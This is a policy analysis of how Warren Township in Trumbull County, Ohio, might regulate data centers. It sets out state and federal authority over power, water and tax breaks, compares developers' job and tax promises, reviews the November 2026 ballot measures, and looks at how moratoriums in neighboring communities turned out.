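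In Pierce, Freeman argued that little of the township's land would suit a large data center, and that most of the suitable land is on or near a closed power plant whose coal ash, according to a county lawsuit, contaminated drinking water. Freeman also feared that diesel from the generators could spill into the Ohio River. Another trustee, Nick Kelly, voted for the ban but worried that moving quickly could weaken its "long-term legitimacy," according to WVXU's *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned*. A resident opposed the ban because the local schools needed money.

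Standards can be so strict that they amount to a ban. Lamb said that Hubbard's draft contained "everything to restrict where they would just walk past," and Tedrow thought it could ban data centers outright. A court could judge such rules by their effect rather than their form. The township would be safer if it could give an engineering reason for each numerical limit and point to a data center that meets it.

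Allowing data centers as a conditional use in industrial districts, under demanding standards, looks safer for Warren Township than a ban. The township would have trouble arguing that none of its land suits a data center when the county planning commission considers the steel site a prime location. If the trustees want a ban anyway, they should also adopt the standards, to take effect if a court strikes the ban down. Otherwise a developer who won in court might be able to build under the general industrial rules.

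## What township zoning does not decide

Even the strictest township zoning would not decide several of the things that worry residents most. Other bodies set electricity rates, license large power plants, issue water permits and grant tax breaks. Some of them could also overrule the township or take the steel site out of its control.

### Electricity rates and the grid

Ohio Edison, part of the Akron company FirstEnergy, owns the local power lines, and the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio decides what it may charge for them. In May Ohio Edison asked to raise a typical household's monthly bill by $4.26 in each of three years, according to FirstEnergy (2026), so by the third year the household would pay about $153 a year more than now. The money would pay for poles, wires and tree trimming across the system, not specifically for serving data centers. On 30 November the commission's staff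 recommended steep cuts to the requests of FirstEnergy's three Ohio utilities, including $394,000 for coffee service, according to Lutz (2026). The commission has not yet held public hearings on the requests.

The commission has done more about data centers in the territory of AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of southern Ohio. In July 2025 it approved a tariff that makes them pay for at least 85% of the energy they say they will use, according to WVXU's *Following DeWine's veto, sales tax break for Ohio data centers survives* (2025). A data center that signed up for 220 megawatts and used 100 would pay for 187. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) describes the commission's August 2026 order on data centers that pay AEP Ohio's default rate. When one plans to increase its use, the utility must buy the additional power separately and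 charge the data center the entire cost.

Neither decision covers Ohio Edison. A bill that failed in June would have required every electric distribution utility to propose a data center tariff. Until the commission or the legislature does something similar, a data center on the steel site would not automatically come under AEP Ohio's terms. Without those terms, Ohio Edison's other customers could be more exposed to costs if the data center used far less power than it had reserved.

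Part of residents' electric bills depends on what happens far outside the township. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, plans the high-voltage network and runs auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Demand anywhere in the region can raise the auction prices. If Warren Township turned a data center away and the developer built it in the next county, township residents would avoid the noise but probably not its effect on power prices.

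The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees PJM and transmission charges. In June, FirstEnergy asked the commission to make data centers pay to connect to the transmission network, a method borrowed from gas pipelines (Howland, 2026, *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection*). The US Senate has since voted 62-33 for a bill that would have the commission write cost protections covering data centers above 20 megawatts (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*). The House has not passed the bill, which lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January.

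### Power plants beside data centers

A developer that cannot get enough power from the grid, or doesn't want to wait for it, can build a gas plant next to the data center. If the plant has a capacity of 50 megawatts or more, the Ohio Power Siting Board decides whether to approve it. The board's seven voting members are the chair of the utilities commission, the heads of five state agencies and an engineer who represents the public. Once the board has issued a certificate, Chapter 4906 of the Ohio Revised Code bars townships from requiring a permit or imposing any other condition on building or running the plant. The same rule covers larger gas pipelines and power lines of 100 kilovolts or more.

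At the density proposed in Pierce Township, a data center on Warren Township's part of the steel site would draw about 220 megawatts, so a power plant to run it would far exceed the threshold and take up much of the land. A 250-megawatt gas plant that the board approved for a Meta data center in New Albany occupies 109 acres, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. That is about half of the site's acreage in Warren Township.

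The board normally has 150 days to act after an application is complete, but only 60 days after receiving it if the plant stands entirely on land that the applicant owns or leases for at least 25 years. If the board misses either deadline, the law treats the application as approved. Warren Township would also need at least 60 days to change its zoning.

The township's influence depends on the type of plant. For a large solar or wind farm, the chairman of the local trustees or a designee joins the board as a voting member for that case, but the township gets no vote on a gas plant. The board has also weighed local opposition very differently. In June it rejected a 180-megawatt solar farm in Clark County because unanimous opposition from local governments and overwhelming public opposition outweighed the project's benefits.

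By comparison, voters in Ashville, a village south of Columbus, rejected the council's agreement with the data center developer EdgeConneX by 1,469 votes to 331 on 3 November. Sixteen days later the board approved an 800-megawatt gas plant for the project, according to Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*. The two cases aren't exact opposites, because the vote was about the village's agreement and not the plant, but the result did not stop the plant. At the same meeting the board approved a 1,350-megawatt plant at Millersport. Ohio now has ten approved gas plants that will serve data centers directly, most of them around Columbus, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio approves two major natural gas power plants for data centers*.

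This may change somewhat in 2027. Amy Acton, the Democrat elected governor in November, takes office on 11 January and will appoint the heads of the five agencies. But she wants data centers to invest in their own power generation, preferably carbon-free, so on-site plants are likely to remain part of the state's policy.

The township's main leverage is over the data center, which the siting board has no authority to approve. O'Connell reports in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* that the board said this about a project near Piketon, in southern Ohio. A plant with no data center to serve has little purpose. Warren Township's commission would do well to make developers disclose their power source when they apply, because after approval the township might have no control over the noisiest part of the site. Pegg's idea for Vienna Township, that data centers generate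 all the power they use above 5 megawatts, would have the drawback of giving the state control of the power plant at any data center of 55 megawatts or more.

Power plants below 50 megawatts generally fall under township zoning unless they belong to a public utility. Section 519.211 of the Ohio Revised Code gives townships no power over the buildings and land a public utility uses to run its business. Ohio Edison could therefore build a substation on the steel site without the zoning inspector's approval. If the township copied the substation rules in McDonald's draft, they would apply only to a substation the developer owned. A developer might claim the exemption for its own small plant, but Ohio courts consider whether a company serves the public, so a developer whose plant had only one customer would have a weak case.

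### River water and wastewater

The state also controls the use of the Mahoning River. Owners of facilities able to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons a day must register with the Ohio Department of Natural Resources. Because the Mahoning drains to the Ohio River, they generally need a permit to consume its water only if they consume more than two million gallons a day, averaged over a month. Marysville estimated that a typical data center would use 630,000 gallons on a peak day. Such a data center could probably take its cooling water from the river without a consumption permit, though the intake would need other approvals.

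A data center that wants to discharge wastewater into the Mahoning needs an individual permit from the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, and residents can comment on the application. The agency had planned a general permit that would have let data centers with similar operations release wastewater into rivers and lakes on the same terms. The public would have taken part only once, when the agency adopted that permit. The agency dropped the plan on 21 July after more than 7,000 comments, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio EPA scraps rule to permit data center discharge into waterways*.

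Most data centers send their wastewater to a treatment plant, and only one in Ohio had permission to discharge into fresh water in July, according to an environmental advocate cited in *Ohio EPA drops plan to permit data center discharge into lakes, rivers* (Donaldson, 2026). An Ohio Chamber of Commerce report estimated that about 80% of cooling water evaporates. At that rate, about 504,000 gallons would evaporate on Marysville's peak day and 126,000 would go to the sewer. The operator of the local treatment plant would have to decide whether the plant could handle the flow and any chemicals in it.

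### Tax breaks

The biggest tax break comes from a state body, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority. It can exempt a data center from 75% to 100% of state and local sales tax on equipment and construction materials for up to 15 years, according to WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks*. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $100 million and keep an annual payroll of at least $1.5 million. The payroll requirement is low, since 10 to 18 employees would meet it at the salaries Oppidan has advertised for McDonald.

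News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers* reported that in 2025 the exemption cost the state almost $1.57 billion, nearly 12 times the forecast, and cost local governments another $446.3 million. On 27 May 2026 Governor Mike DeWine told the authority to stop considering new requests while legislators studied the industry. In August he left the exemption's future to the next governor, according to Donaldson's *DeWine* (2026), so the decision now falls to Acton and the legislature.

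The pause might not affect the steel site. Amazon, Meta and Google have older contracts that cover any data center they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). If one of them built there, Trumbull County could lose sales tax on the equipment without any local official voting for it.

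County commissioners normally negotiate property tax abatements on township land, though the main state programs give the trustees some say. These abatements can be large. Meta's data center in Wood County has a 75% abatement for 15 years, according to *Growing Concerns About Hyperscale Data Center Plans Now Include Large Gas Plant* (2026), a statement from FreshWater Accountability Project Ohio, which opposes such projects.

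### Developers' promises of jobs and revenue

Two developers have made specific promises in Trumbull County while seeking local support. In September, more than 190 people heard Oppidan present its plans for the former McDonald Steel property, which covers 360 acres, the same as the Copperweld property. Oppidan promised 250 full-time jobs paying $85,000 to $150,000, and $7.3 million a year in property tax, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Company officials address proposed data center for McDonald* (2026). In Lordstown, Bristolville promised 120 permanent jobs, 1,600 construction jobs and $10.8 million to update the village's water system, as Litowitz reported. That one-time contribution would equal 0.3% of the project's $3.6 billion value.

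A third promise can be measured in jobs per megawatt. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, expects 300 to 400 permanent jobs at the first 800-megawatt data center it plans near Piketon, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio*.

| Project | Permanent jobs promised | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppidan, McDonald | 250 | 9 to 12 data center buildings | 21 to 28 jobs per building |
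| Bristolville, Lordstown | 120 | 4 data center buildings | 30 jobs per building |
| SB Energy, Piketon | 300 to 400 | 800 megawatts | 38 to 50 jobs per 100 megawatts |

The first two agree fairly well, but the third suggests that Oppidan's number is somewhat high. At SB Energy's ratio, 250 jobs would require 500 to 667 megawatts. At Pierce Township's density, 360 acres would hold only 360 megawatts, which would mean 135 to 180 jobs at the same ratio. On Warren Township's part of the steel site, 220 megawatts would mean 83 to 110 jobs. The mill had more than 150 workers when it closed.

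These comparisons only test one promise against another. Results from data centers already operating in Ohio are harder to come by, and they mostly concern tax rather than jobs. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation put the industry's contribution to state and local tax at more than $1 billion in 2024, of which only $260 million was direct, according to WVXU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The rest would have come through effects on other businesses and workers, which a study has to estimate. In the same year the state gave up $554 million through the sales tax exemption, more than twice the direct revenue, by the figures in CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. (That is not a net loss if the data centers would otherwise have gone to another state, and 38 states offer some version of the exemption.)

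The study makes the size of Oppidan's tax figure look plausible. Spread over roughly 200 data centers, $260 million is $1.3 million each in state and local taxes of all kinds. Oppidan's $7.3 million is between $600,000 and $800,000 per building in property tax alone. The comparison is rough because data center counts vary.

Warren Township would receive only part of the property tax. In Ohio, school districts usually receive the largest share, and the county, the township and other local services divide the rest. An abatement like Meta's would cut the total from $7.3 million a year to about $1.8 million, a loss of $82 million over 15 years. Even the reduced amount would be far more than the tax due on the steel site in 2026, which was about $48,000.

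Jobs add less to a township's budget than to a village's because Ohio lets cities and villages, but not townships, tax wages earned within their borders. With Oppidan's promised payroll of $21 million to $37.5 million, each 1% of income tax would bring McDonald $212,500 to $375,000 a year. The same jobs on the Copperweld land would bring Warren Township no income tax unless it set up a joint district with a city. The workers may not live nearby either. Oppidan says 85% of employees at its other data centers live within 25 miles, but a 25-mile radius around the steel site includes Youngstown and part of Pennsylvania.

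### Annexation by a city

Ohio land normally moves from a township to a city when its owners petition the county commissioners and the city agrees to take it. The city then controls zoning and can tax wages earned there, so it may welcome a project the township does not want. WCPO reported that the city of Trenton itself had filed the petition for Amazon's campus before backing out. Amazon's plan may have continued after that. On 3 December, Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, still described the 18-building campus as a proposal.

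The steel site would be easier to annex in one respect, because Warren Steel owns most or all of the land and very few signatures would be needed. Ohio has a faster annexation procedure for tracts of up to 500 acres when every owner signs, and that procedure limits a township's grounds for objecting. The land would also have to share enough of its boundary with the city of Warren, and the city would have to promise services. A developer would have a reason to try only if the city offered easier terms than the two townships.

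### State and federal legislation

The legislature could overrule the township more directly, because township zoning exists only by state law. In May it formed the Joint Data Center Committee, with six Republicans and two Democrats. One of its chairmen called the committee "a fact finding effort" in WVXU's *Ohio lawmakers create bipartisan committee to get 'accurate, relevant' info* (2026). Within weeks, legislators had turned House Bill 646 into a data center bill of nearly 50 pages. According to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers unveil data center regulations*, the bill would have created a separate electric rate class and required closed-loop cooling or good conservation practice. It would also have cut the sales tax exemption for new projects to 50%, or to 75% for projects that could generate their own power and were built on brownfields, which are previously developed and often contaminated land.

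The bill died in June when House members objected to keeping any of the tax break. The leaders of both chambers said in November that they might return to the subject before the session ends this month (Henry, 2026, *Lame duck data center legislation?*). A separate proposal, Senate Bill 374, would end new exemptions from October 2027. It had its first hearing on 17 November, a week before Warren Township's vote.

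The discussion of that bill produced the most serious threat to the township so far. Senator George Lang, a Republican from southwest Ohio, raised the possibility of ending local moratoriums in exchange for ending the state tax break. Senator Louis Blessing, one of the bill's sponsors, suggested a statewide siting process like the one for power plants. Lang's trade would cancel Warren Township's moratorium, and Blessing's process could make the township's permanent rules irrelevant. Neither is close to becoming law, and legislators would have to vote to remove local control weeks after voters across the state had used it against data centers.

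Acton's plans offer the township less protection than they may seem to. She campaigned on a "conditional moratorium" that would still allow new data centers if they covered their own costs, used union labor and chose brownfields over farmland, among other conditions. Much of this needs the legislature's approval, and Republicans kept their majorities there. The Copperweld property is a brownfield, and both Acton's conditions and the larger tax break in House Bill 646 would tend to steer developers toward such land.

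Federal law has so far left the siting of data centers on private land, such as the steel site, to state and local governments. The Piketon project is on US Department of Energy land, where local zoning has little force. The main proposals in Congress concern the cost of power. Greg Landsman, a Democratic representative from Cincinnati, has a bill that would let the federal energy commission approve the rates that certain utilities charge data centers above 50 megawatts. He plans a larger package for the new Congress that also covers water use and secrecy agreements. These measures could override state decisions on electricity, but they would not determine where a data center may be built in Warren Township.

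### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, Ohio voters decided 21 local ballot questions about data centers and voted against the industry on every one. The table lists the measures that set rules for future projects, with unofficial results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*.

| Type of measure | Where it passed, with share of the vote |
|---|---|
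| Ban above 25 megawatts | Trenton 80%, Sunbury 79%, Pataskala 74%, Piqua 67%, Defiance 65%, Conneaut 64%, Oregon 61% |
| Ban above 7.5 megawatts | Urbana 77% |
| Ban on all data centers | Granville 82%, Upper Sandusky 77%, Hubbard (city) 76% |
| Citywide vote on each large development | Grove City 54.6% |
| Noise rules, and a bond to back promises of jobs and tax revenue | Perry 87% |
| Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | Monroe Township 60%, Sprigg Township 53% |

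Voters also reversed four rezonings near a proposed data center in Wilmington, and in an advisory vote in Monroeville, 87% opposed allowing data centers. Voters recalled three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor in Urbana.

Most of the bans were charter amendments. A charter is a local constitution that Ohio's cities and villages can adopt under their home-rule powers, and residents can amend it by petition and a vote. Townships have no charters, so the more than four million Ohioans who live in unincorporated townships, according to Johnson and Johnson Ohio, cannot use this method. In Trumbull County, residents of the city of Hubbard have banned data centers outright, while the surrounding Hubbard Township is still working on rules.

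Monroe and Sprigg could vote because Ohio law requires voters to approve a township's first zoning plan. Warren Township already has zoning. Its residents can petition for a referendum on an amendment the trustees have adopted, but they cannot put their own ban on the ballot.

Township residents can sign the petition for a statewide ban. The volunteer group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit new data centers with a demand above 25 megawatts. It missed the July deadline for the 2026 ballot and is aiming for November 2027. An organizer estimated in mid-November that the group had about 150,000 signatures, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It will probably need more than 459,000 valid signatures, because the threshold is 10% of the votes cast for governor and turnout this year was high. The group has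 gathered about 21,000 a month since April. To finish by the start of next July, it would need about 41,000 a month, and more to allow for invalid signatures.

If the amendment passed, it would override any township rule that allowed a larger data center and would outlaw most of what a hyperscale developer might want to do on the steel site.

### The industry's response

Shortly after the election, the advocacy group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge." The group's members promise to be transparent, pay their own way on power, support the grid, use little water, fit projects to their surroundings, create competitive local jobs and invest in the community, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*. Members include Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage.

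The pledge addresses many of the residents' complaints, but it is voluntary and, as described, contains no specific numbers. A company could keep it and still disappoint its neighbors. For example, Vantage's data center at Millersport will get its power from the new 1,350-megawatt gas plant, which avoids burdening other electricity customers but puts a very large power station beside the site. Perry's voters took a firmer approach and required a developer to post a bond before receiving tax incentives. Warren Township could press for similar terms in any abatement the county negotiates.

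Steve Everly, a spokesperson for Infrastructure for America, wants communities to regulate data centers instead of banning them, which is roughly what Warren Township's trustees say they are preparing to do. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, hopes to persuade communities to lift their bans. Its Midwest director of government affairs, Brad Tietz, also wants a statewide framework that could "parse out" bad actors. Such a framework could set minimum standards that townships could add to, or it could replace their rules with the state's.

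## What earlier pauses nearby have produced

Warren Township was at least the ninth local government in Trumbull County to pause data centers in 2026. None of the nine is known to have data center rules in force. Between January and June, five of them adopted pauses of about six months, and officials have since extended four of those. The fifth, in Braceville Township, ran out on 2 December with no reported extension.

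### The record in Trumbull County

Most of the dates and terms below come from the Tribune Chronicle and The Vindicator. The scope of Lordstown's ordinance comes from the official notice in the Village Council's *January 5 2026 Public Hearing* (2026).

| Place | Vote and first term | What it stops | Project in view | Extended | Data center rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lordstown (village) | 5 January, unanimous, 180 days | Permits, and receiving or processing applications | Bristolville's $3.6 billion project | To about 1 January 2027 | None reported |
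| Hubbard Township | 10 February, 2-1, one year | Data centers entering the township | An inquiry, no application | Not yet due | Draft, with hearings in September and October |
| Vienna Township | 17 February, 2-1, 180 days | Data centers in the township | None reported | To 16 October | Draft sent to county planners in August |
| Weathersfield Township | April, 3-0, six months | Building, zoning or approval | A site partly in the township, no application | To April 2027 | In preparation |
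| Braceville Township | 2 June, unanimous, six months | Permits and applications | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Howland Township | June, count not reported, six months | All zoning applications and other approvals | None | To about June 2027 | Draft under revision |
| Warren (city) | 9 September, unanimous, one year | Projects larger than 1,000 square feet | None reported | Not yet due | Committee to report within nine months |
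| Champion Township | November, count not reported, three months | Issuing permits | None | Not yet due | In preparation |
| Warren Township | 24 November, 3-0, six months | Zoning applications | None | Not yet due | Discussion set for 7 December |

The Vindicator reported the Hubbard Township vote as 2-1 but also wrote that the third trustee, Monica Baker, abstained, so perhaps nobody voted no.

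The city of Warren is the only one of the nine with a reported size threshold. Its moratorium exempts data centers smaller than 1,000 square feet, so a clinic or a bank can still install a small server room. The ordinance also exempts the operation and ordinary maintenance of existing data centers, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Warren OKs one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Warren Township could copy both provisions if its resolution is as broad as Wilson described.

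### Six months that became a year

Weathersfield's trustees had a township administrator and a law director to help them, but in September, with about a month left in their pause, they still extended it by six months. Trustee Ed Whittaker called the work "a huge undertaking" that would not happen overnight, the Tribune Chronicle reported.

No one had applied to build in Weathersfield, but the trustees knew of a possible project. According to The Vindicator's *Weathersfield adopts moratorium on data centers*, a company called Bitdeer was interested in the site of a former Ohio Edison power plant on Belmont Avenue. The site has four parcels, three in the township and one in the city of Niles. Weathersfield's code already did not include data centers among the uses allowed on the township parcels, so Bitdeer would have needed a variance even without a moratorium.

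Bitdeer started a petition to annex the three parcels to Niles, which no township moratorium could prevent. The trustees said they would seek an agreement with Niles on land use, infrastructure, environmental effects and public safety before any annexation. Their chairman, Steve Gerberry, said annexation talks had not yet begun.

While the city of Warren's own pause lasts, Warren Township has less to fear from annexation, because a developer would gain little by having the city annex the Copperweld steel site. The pause runs to about September 2027, though Councilman Greg Greathouse said the council could lift it earlier if the review committee finished its work and the city adopted its recommendations. Mayor Doug Franklin said the city lacks the "footprint" for the largest data centers. Annexing the steel site would provide it, so the township's trustees have a reason to watch what the committee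 recommends.

Lordstown has had the longest time to study the subject. In January, Mayor Jackie Woodward appointed three council members to a committee on all moratoriums, not only those on data centers, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Lordstown sets up new moratorium committee* (2026). The village then brought in a consultant, Brian Frantz, who told the committee that the volunteers on the planning and zoning boards needed professional advice and precise code language, partly so that the village solicitor could defend against lawsuits. He also wanted the village to find ways to secure revenue from data centers.

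Lordstown's council extended the pause on 15 June for another 180 days, starting on 5 July. More than 50 people had come to the January hearing. The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported that few came in June and only one of them spoke. The second term ends about 1 January, so the council has less than a month to finish its rules, extend again or let the pause lapse. The village's court victory over Bristolville is a result that no other pause in the county has matched.

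Howland's trustees voted on 12 November to extend the township's moratorium, about a month before the deadline. They had a draft amendment, but the zoning commission was still refining it and had yet to hold public hearings, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Howland extends data center moratorium* (2026). An extension was unavoidable by then, because a township amendment takes at least 60 days from its formal start and could not have taken effect before 11 January even if the process had begun on the day of the vote. "It seems like every week, we get more information," said Kim Mascarella, the planning director.

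At Howland's June meeting, Trustee James LaPolla asked whether the moratorium covered the joint economic development district that oversees the Kimberly-Clark project, which straddles Howland and Warren townships. Ohio governments use such districts to develop land together and share the tax revenue. The Tribune Chronicle reported that Mascarella said the district's board had generally adopted the township's zoning but was "its own entity." Warren Township's trustees should find out whether their own moratorium covers the part of the district in their township.

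Vienna moved fastest. Trustee Mike Haddle said he got Hubbard Township's moratorium and "basically copied it" (Cantwell, 2026, *Vienna places moratorium on data centers*). By August the zoning inspector had sent draft rules to the county planning commission and expected them back in September. Haddle proposed extending the moratorium by 90 days, arguing that someone could file the next day and "we don't have anything actually in place" (Cantwell, 2026, *Vienna extends data center moratorium*). Trustee Phil Pegg thought an extension was unnecessary, and the board settled on 60 days, to 16 October.

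Sixty days was probably too short for Vienna to adopt new rules. If the formal amendment began when the inspector sent the text to the county, the rules could have taken effect in early October at the earliest, if both boards held their hearings as quickly as the law allows. Unless Vienna met that schedule or extended the moratorium again, it went part of the fall with neither a moratorium nor new rules.

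Braceville may be in that position now. Its moratorium took effect immediately on Tuesday 2 June, so its six months ended on Wednesday 2 December. If its trustees still meet on the first Tuesday of the month, they could have extended it at their meeting on 1 December, the day before the deadline.

Most townships elsewhere in Ohio started with longer pauses. *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), an inventory compiled in April, has 35 entries, including 15 for townships. Eleven of those 15 are for twelve months, and none are for six. The only township pause shorter than Warren Township's was Washington Township's, at 90 days, and that board had a six-month extension on its agenda after two months. The inventory is incomplete, since it omits Vienna, and it includes a few proposals that had not passed. But it fits the pattern in Trumbull County, where townships that started with six months are mostly ending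 up with about a year.

There is a case for starting with six months and then extending to a year. The Scioto Post reported that in Scioto Township, where the trustees chose twelve months, Wolfe had argued for six, partly because the board could extend later, and had questioned whether a full year was legal. A second vote also makes trustees explain in public why the rules are unfinished. That check was weak in Lordstown, where one resident spoke at the hearing.

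### Jerome, Shalersville and other pauses outside the county

Jerome Township's nine-month pause, adopted unanimously on 3 September 2025, is the earliest in the inventory. The township already had two Amazon data centers, so its trustees knew more about what they were regulating than Warren Township's do. Trustee Wezlynn Davis said data centers bring few jobs and a low return, and that county officials had granted the existing ones ten-year tax abatements. Amazon replied that it had paid $1.1 million in property tax in Union County in 2024 and supported an average of 2,360 full-time-equivalent jobs there each year, according to WVXU. The company did not specify how many were permanent data center jobs.

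Davis said the moratorium affected up to four projects already in the works, though Jerome Township still approved some data center permits after it began. The nine-month period ended around 3 June 2026. It is unclear whether the trustees had by then made data centers a conditional use, Davis's main aim. Jerome's experience is a warning about timing, since the township acted when developers were already well advanced.

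A moratorium in Shalersville Township, in Portage County, did not stop a developer from planning a data center there. While it was in force, Bitdeer, the company interested in the Niles site, had a contract to buy about 257 acres in a business park in the township. With a local partner, Geis Development, it planned 14 data halls and an office building, which would cost more than $300 million to build, before equipment. The two companies held an open house for hundreds of residents and arranged to present the project to the trustees in June, News 5 Cleveland reported. They said they would seek no tax breaks and that the first buildings would use 350 gallons of water a day.

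The moratorium was due to end in early November. Shalersville's trustees have since adopted their 25-megawatt limit, which the developers' lawyer says does not cover an application already on file. The pause gave the trustees months to prepare a code, but it also gave Bitdeer time to prepare an application. In Warren Township, the foreclosure makes it harder for a developer to prepare an application during the pause but does not prevent it.

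Pierce Township began an eight-month pause in February 2026. The trustees have extended it twice, first to February 2027 and then, a week after Crane presented its proposal, to 31 May, according to WVXU's *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium* (2026). They have since asked for a ban.

*Ohio Moratoria* reports that the city of Maumee rescinded its twelve-month moratorium and reclassified data centers as conditional uses in manufacturing districts. South Bloomfield, a village south of Columbus, reportedly adopted a new code that doesn't list data centers among its permitted uses. In nearby Ashville, the council appears to have dropped its pause in favor of the development agreement with EdgeConneX that voters rejected in November. The vote to adopt a moratorium is therefore a poor guide to whether it will end in conditional approval, exclusion or a negotiated deal.

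### What so few cases can show

The Trumbull County record supports a rough forecast that Warren Township will need more than six months, but it is much weaker evidence of what a moratorium causes. Most of the nine places had no applicant, so the absence of a data center in Braceville or Howland doesn't show whether the pause there had any effect. Because all nine pauses began within eleven months and officials borrowed from one another, the votes are more like one idea spreading through the county than nine independent judgments.

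Two places in the county that apparently had no pause allow a rough comparison with the townships that did. In September, Bristol Township trustee Rhonda Snyder was preparing to start on rules based on the county planning commission's template. The Tribune Chronicle's *Bristol to prepare regulations for data centers* (2026) mentions no moratorium. Bristol zoning commission member Ken Weeks warned that "nothing will be done overnight." By one resident's account, the village of McDonald spent 18 months gathering information and preparing ordinances without a pause, and in September it had a draft out for review. Neither place seems to have been much quicker or slower than the townships that paused.

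A third township, Southington, was preparing a moratorium in June and planned a public hearing first, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Zoning officials review data centers* (2026). Trustee Chuck Vanek said the township has few industrial areas, where a data center would have to go. Places with more land where data centers could be built have more reason both to pause and to expect developers. So if data centers eventually cluster in communities that once had moratoriums, that would not show that the moratoriums attracted them.

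Boards may keep extending their moratoriums because the rules are too complicated for part-time boards to write in six months, as Whittaker said, or because they work more slowly when they know they can extend. Both explanations fit the delays in Weathersfield and in Howland, where trustee Matthew Vansuch said the zoning commission had been busy with other work when data centers came up.

### Arguments over pausing

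#### Time to learn

T.C. Rogers, president of the Butler County commissioners, said developers couldn't answer some of the commissioners' pertinent questions. "It's almost like, 'Sign here and we'll work it out,'" Rogers told WVXU. A pause lets officials wait for answers before they have to decide on an application.

Minniear of Liberty Township replies that a year may not settle the questions and that a permanent hearing requirement does not expire. Molly Bryden of Policy Matters Ohio takes a position between the two. She told WVXU that moratoriums can help local governments revisit their zoning but are ineffective in the long term unless those governments make a meaningful effort to do so. That is hard to dispute, and it suggests judging a township by its drafts and hearings. By this standard, Vienna and Howland have used their time reasonably well, though neither finished within the first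 term. Warren County's commissioners had adopted no rules at their 60-day review, but that is too early to hold it against them.

#### A stronger bargaining position

Warren County Commissioner Shannon Jones asked at that review whether the county had "whatever leverage we need to make rational decisions," according to WCPO. A moratorium can provide leverage because developers who cannot apply have a reason to negotiate.

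During Hubbard Township's moratorium, a developer who wanted to invest $2 billion in a data center on 75 acres was willing to give the township between $10 million and $30 million, according to trustee Jason Tedrow. That is 0.5% to 1.5% of the investment, a larger share than the 0.3% Bristolville offered Lordstown for its water system. Tedrow, who opposes data centers, told residents about the offer so that nobody could later complain of higher property taxes. Resident Melissa Wade told the trustees she would "much rather pay higher taxes than open that door," The Vindicator reported.

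The pause may not have produced the offer, since Oppidan was trying to win over McDonald with promises of jobs and tax revenue when that village had no moratorium. A pause also gives trustees leverage only if they are willing to approve a data center. Pierce Township's trustees intend to refuse every one, so a better offer would not help them.

#### Acting before anyone applies

In February, Tedrow cited Lordstown and Jerome as places that waited until developers filed paperwork and then had to drop much of what they tried. Lordstown has since won in court, so his example is partly out of date. His legal point still holds, because a completed permit application could have changed that result.

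McDonald's residents made a similar argument in September, before Oppidan's presentation. Joe Guarino said existing zoning would not protect the village and a moratorium would give it time to prepare. Elizabeth Johnson pointed out that the surrounding communities had moratoriums, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *McDonald residents request moratorium for data centers* (2026). Councilwoman Kerry Reckard wanted to hear from Oppidan first. Mayor Ray Lewis appreciated that the company had come to the village before buying the property, and said he would like to see some kind of business there.

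Reckard's position was reasonable as a courtesy but legally risky. A council can listen to a developer just as well during a moratorium, as Shalersville's arrangements with Bitdeer show. Without one, it has to trust the company not to file an application while the village is still listening.

#### Delay and lost investment

The complaint that a pause drives business away came up this week in Bow, New Hampshire, where the owner of a closed coal plant is exploring a 350-megawatt data center. Like the Copperweld property, the site has an industrial past, and no one has filed an application. The plant was once the town's largest taxpayer. Judson Malone, a resident, said a one-year moratorium would be "yet another sign that Bow is closed for business," according to NEPM's *Bow residents divided over moratorium on data centers* (2026).

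Karri Makinen, Bow's director of community development, answered that the pause was temporary and would give the town time to work on its regulations. Mark McGrail, a Lordstown councilman, had given the same answer in January, saying the village's moratorium was "not antibusiness," as quoted in The Vindicator's *Lordstown OKs moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Developers' behavior gives McGrail some support. Crane pitched its project to Pierce Township during a moratorium, and a developer approached Hubbard Township during another. Paul Hanson, Bitdeer's senior project manager, did not condemn Shalersville's pause and hoped communities would use the time to investigate both pros and cons. But a company that saw a moratorium and never called would not appear in the newspapers, so these cases cannot show how much investment the pauses have cost.

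It is also unclear how much tax revenue a community loses by waiting. Tom Bennett, another speaker in Bow, wanted a thorough tax analysis of whatever would be built and a study of its effect on surrounding properties, because he expected people to seek large reductions in their own property taxes. A community loses the most when a buyer is ready to build and will go elsewhere if delayed. The Copperweld site has no announced buyer and no clear title, so a six-month pause costs Warren Township less than it would cost Bow.

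#### Suspicion that rules will open the door

Some opponents of data centers distrust these regulations and moratoriums. In Twin Township, in western Ohio, almost 100 people attended a meeting where the trustees approved proposed data center regulations and prepared for a vote on a moratorium on 4 December. Tracy Lauric, a resident, said, "I feel like this is all so that we get a data center." Wayne Stutz, the president of the trustees, replied that they were not trying to "slip something into the back door," according to WHIO-TV's *Township prepares for vote on a data center moratorium* (2026). Stutz doesn't want a data center and said the rules would make one very difficult to build.

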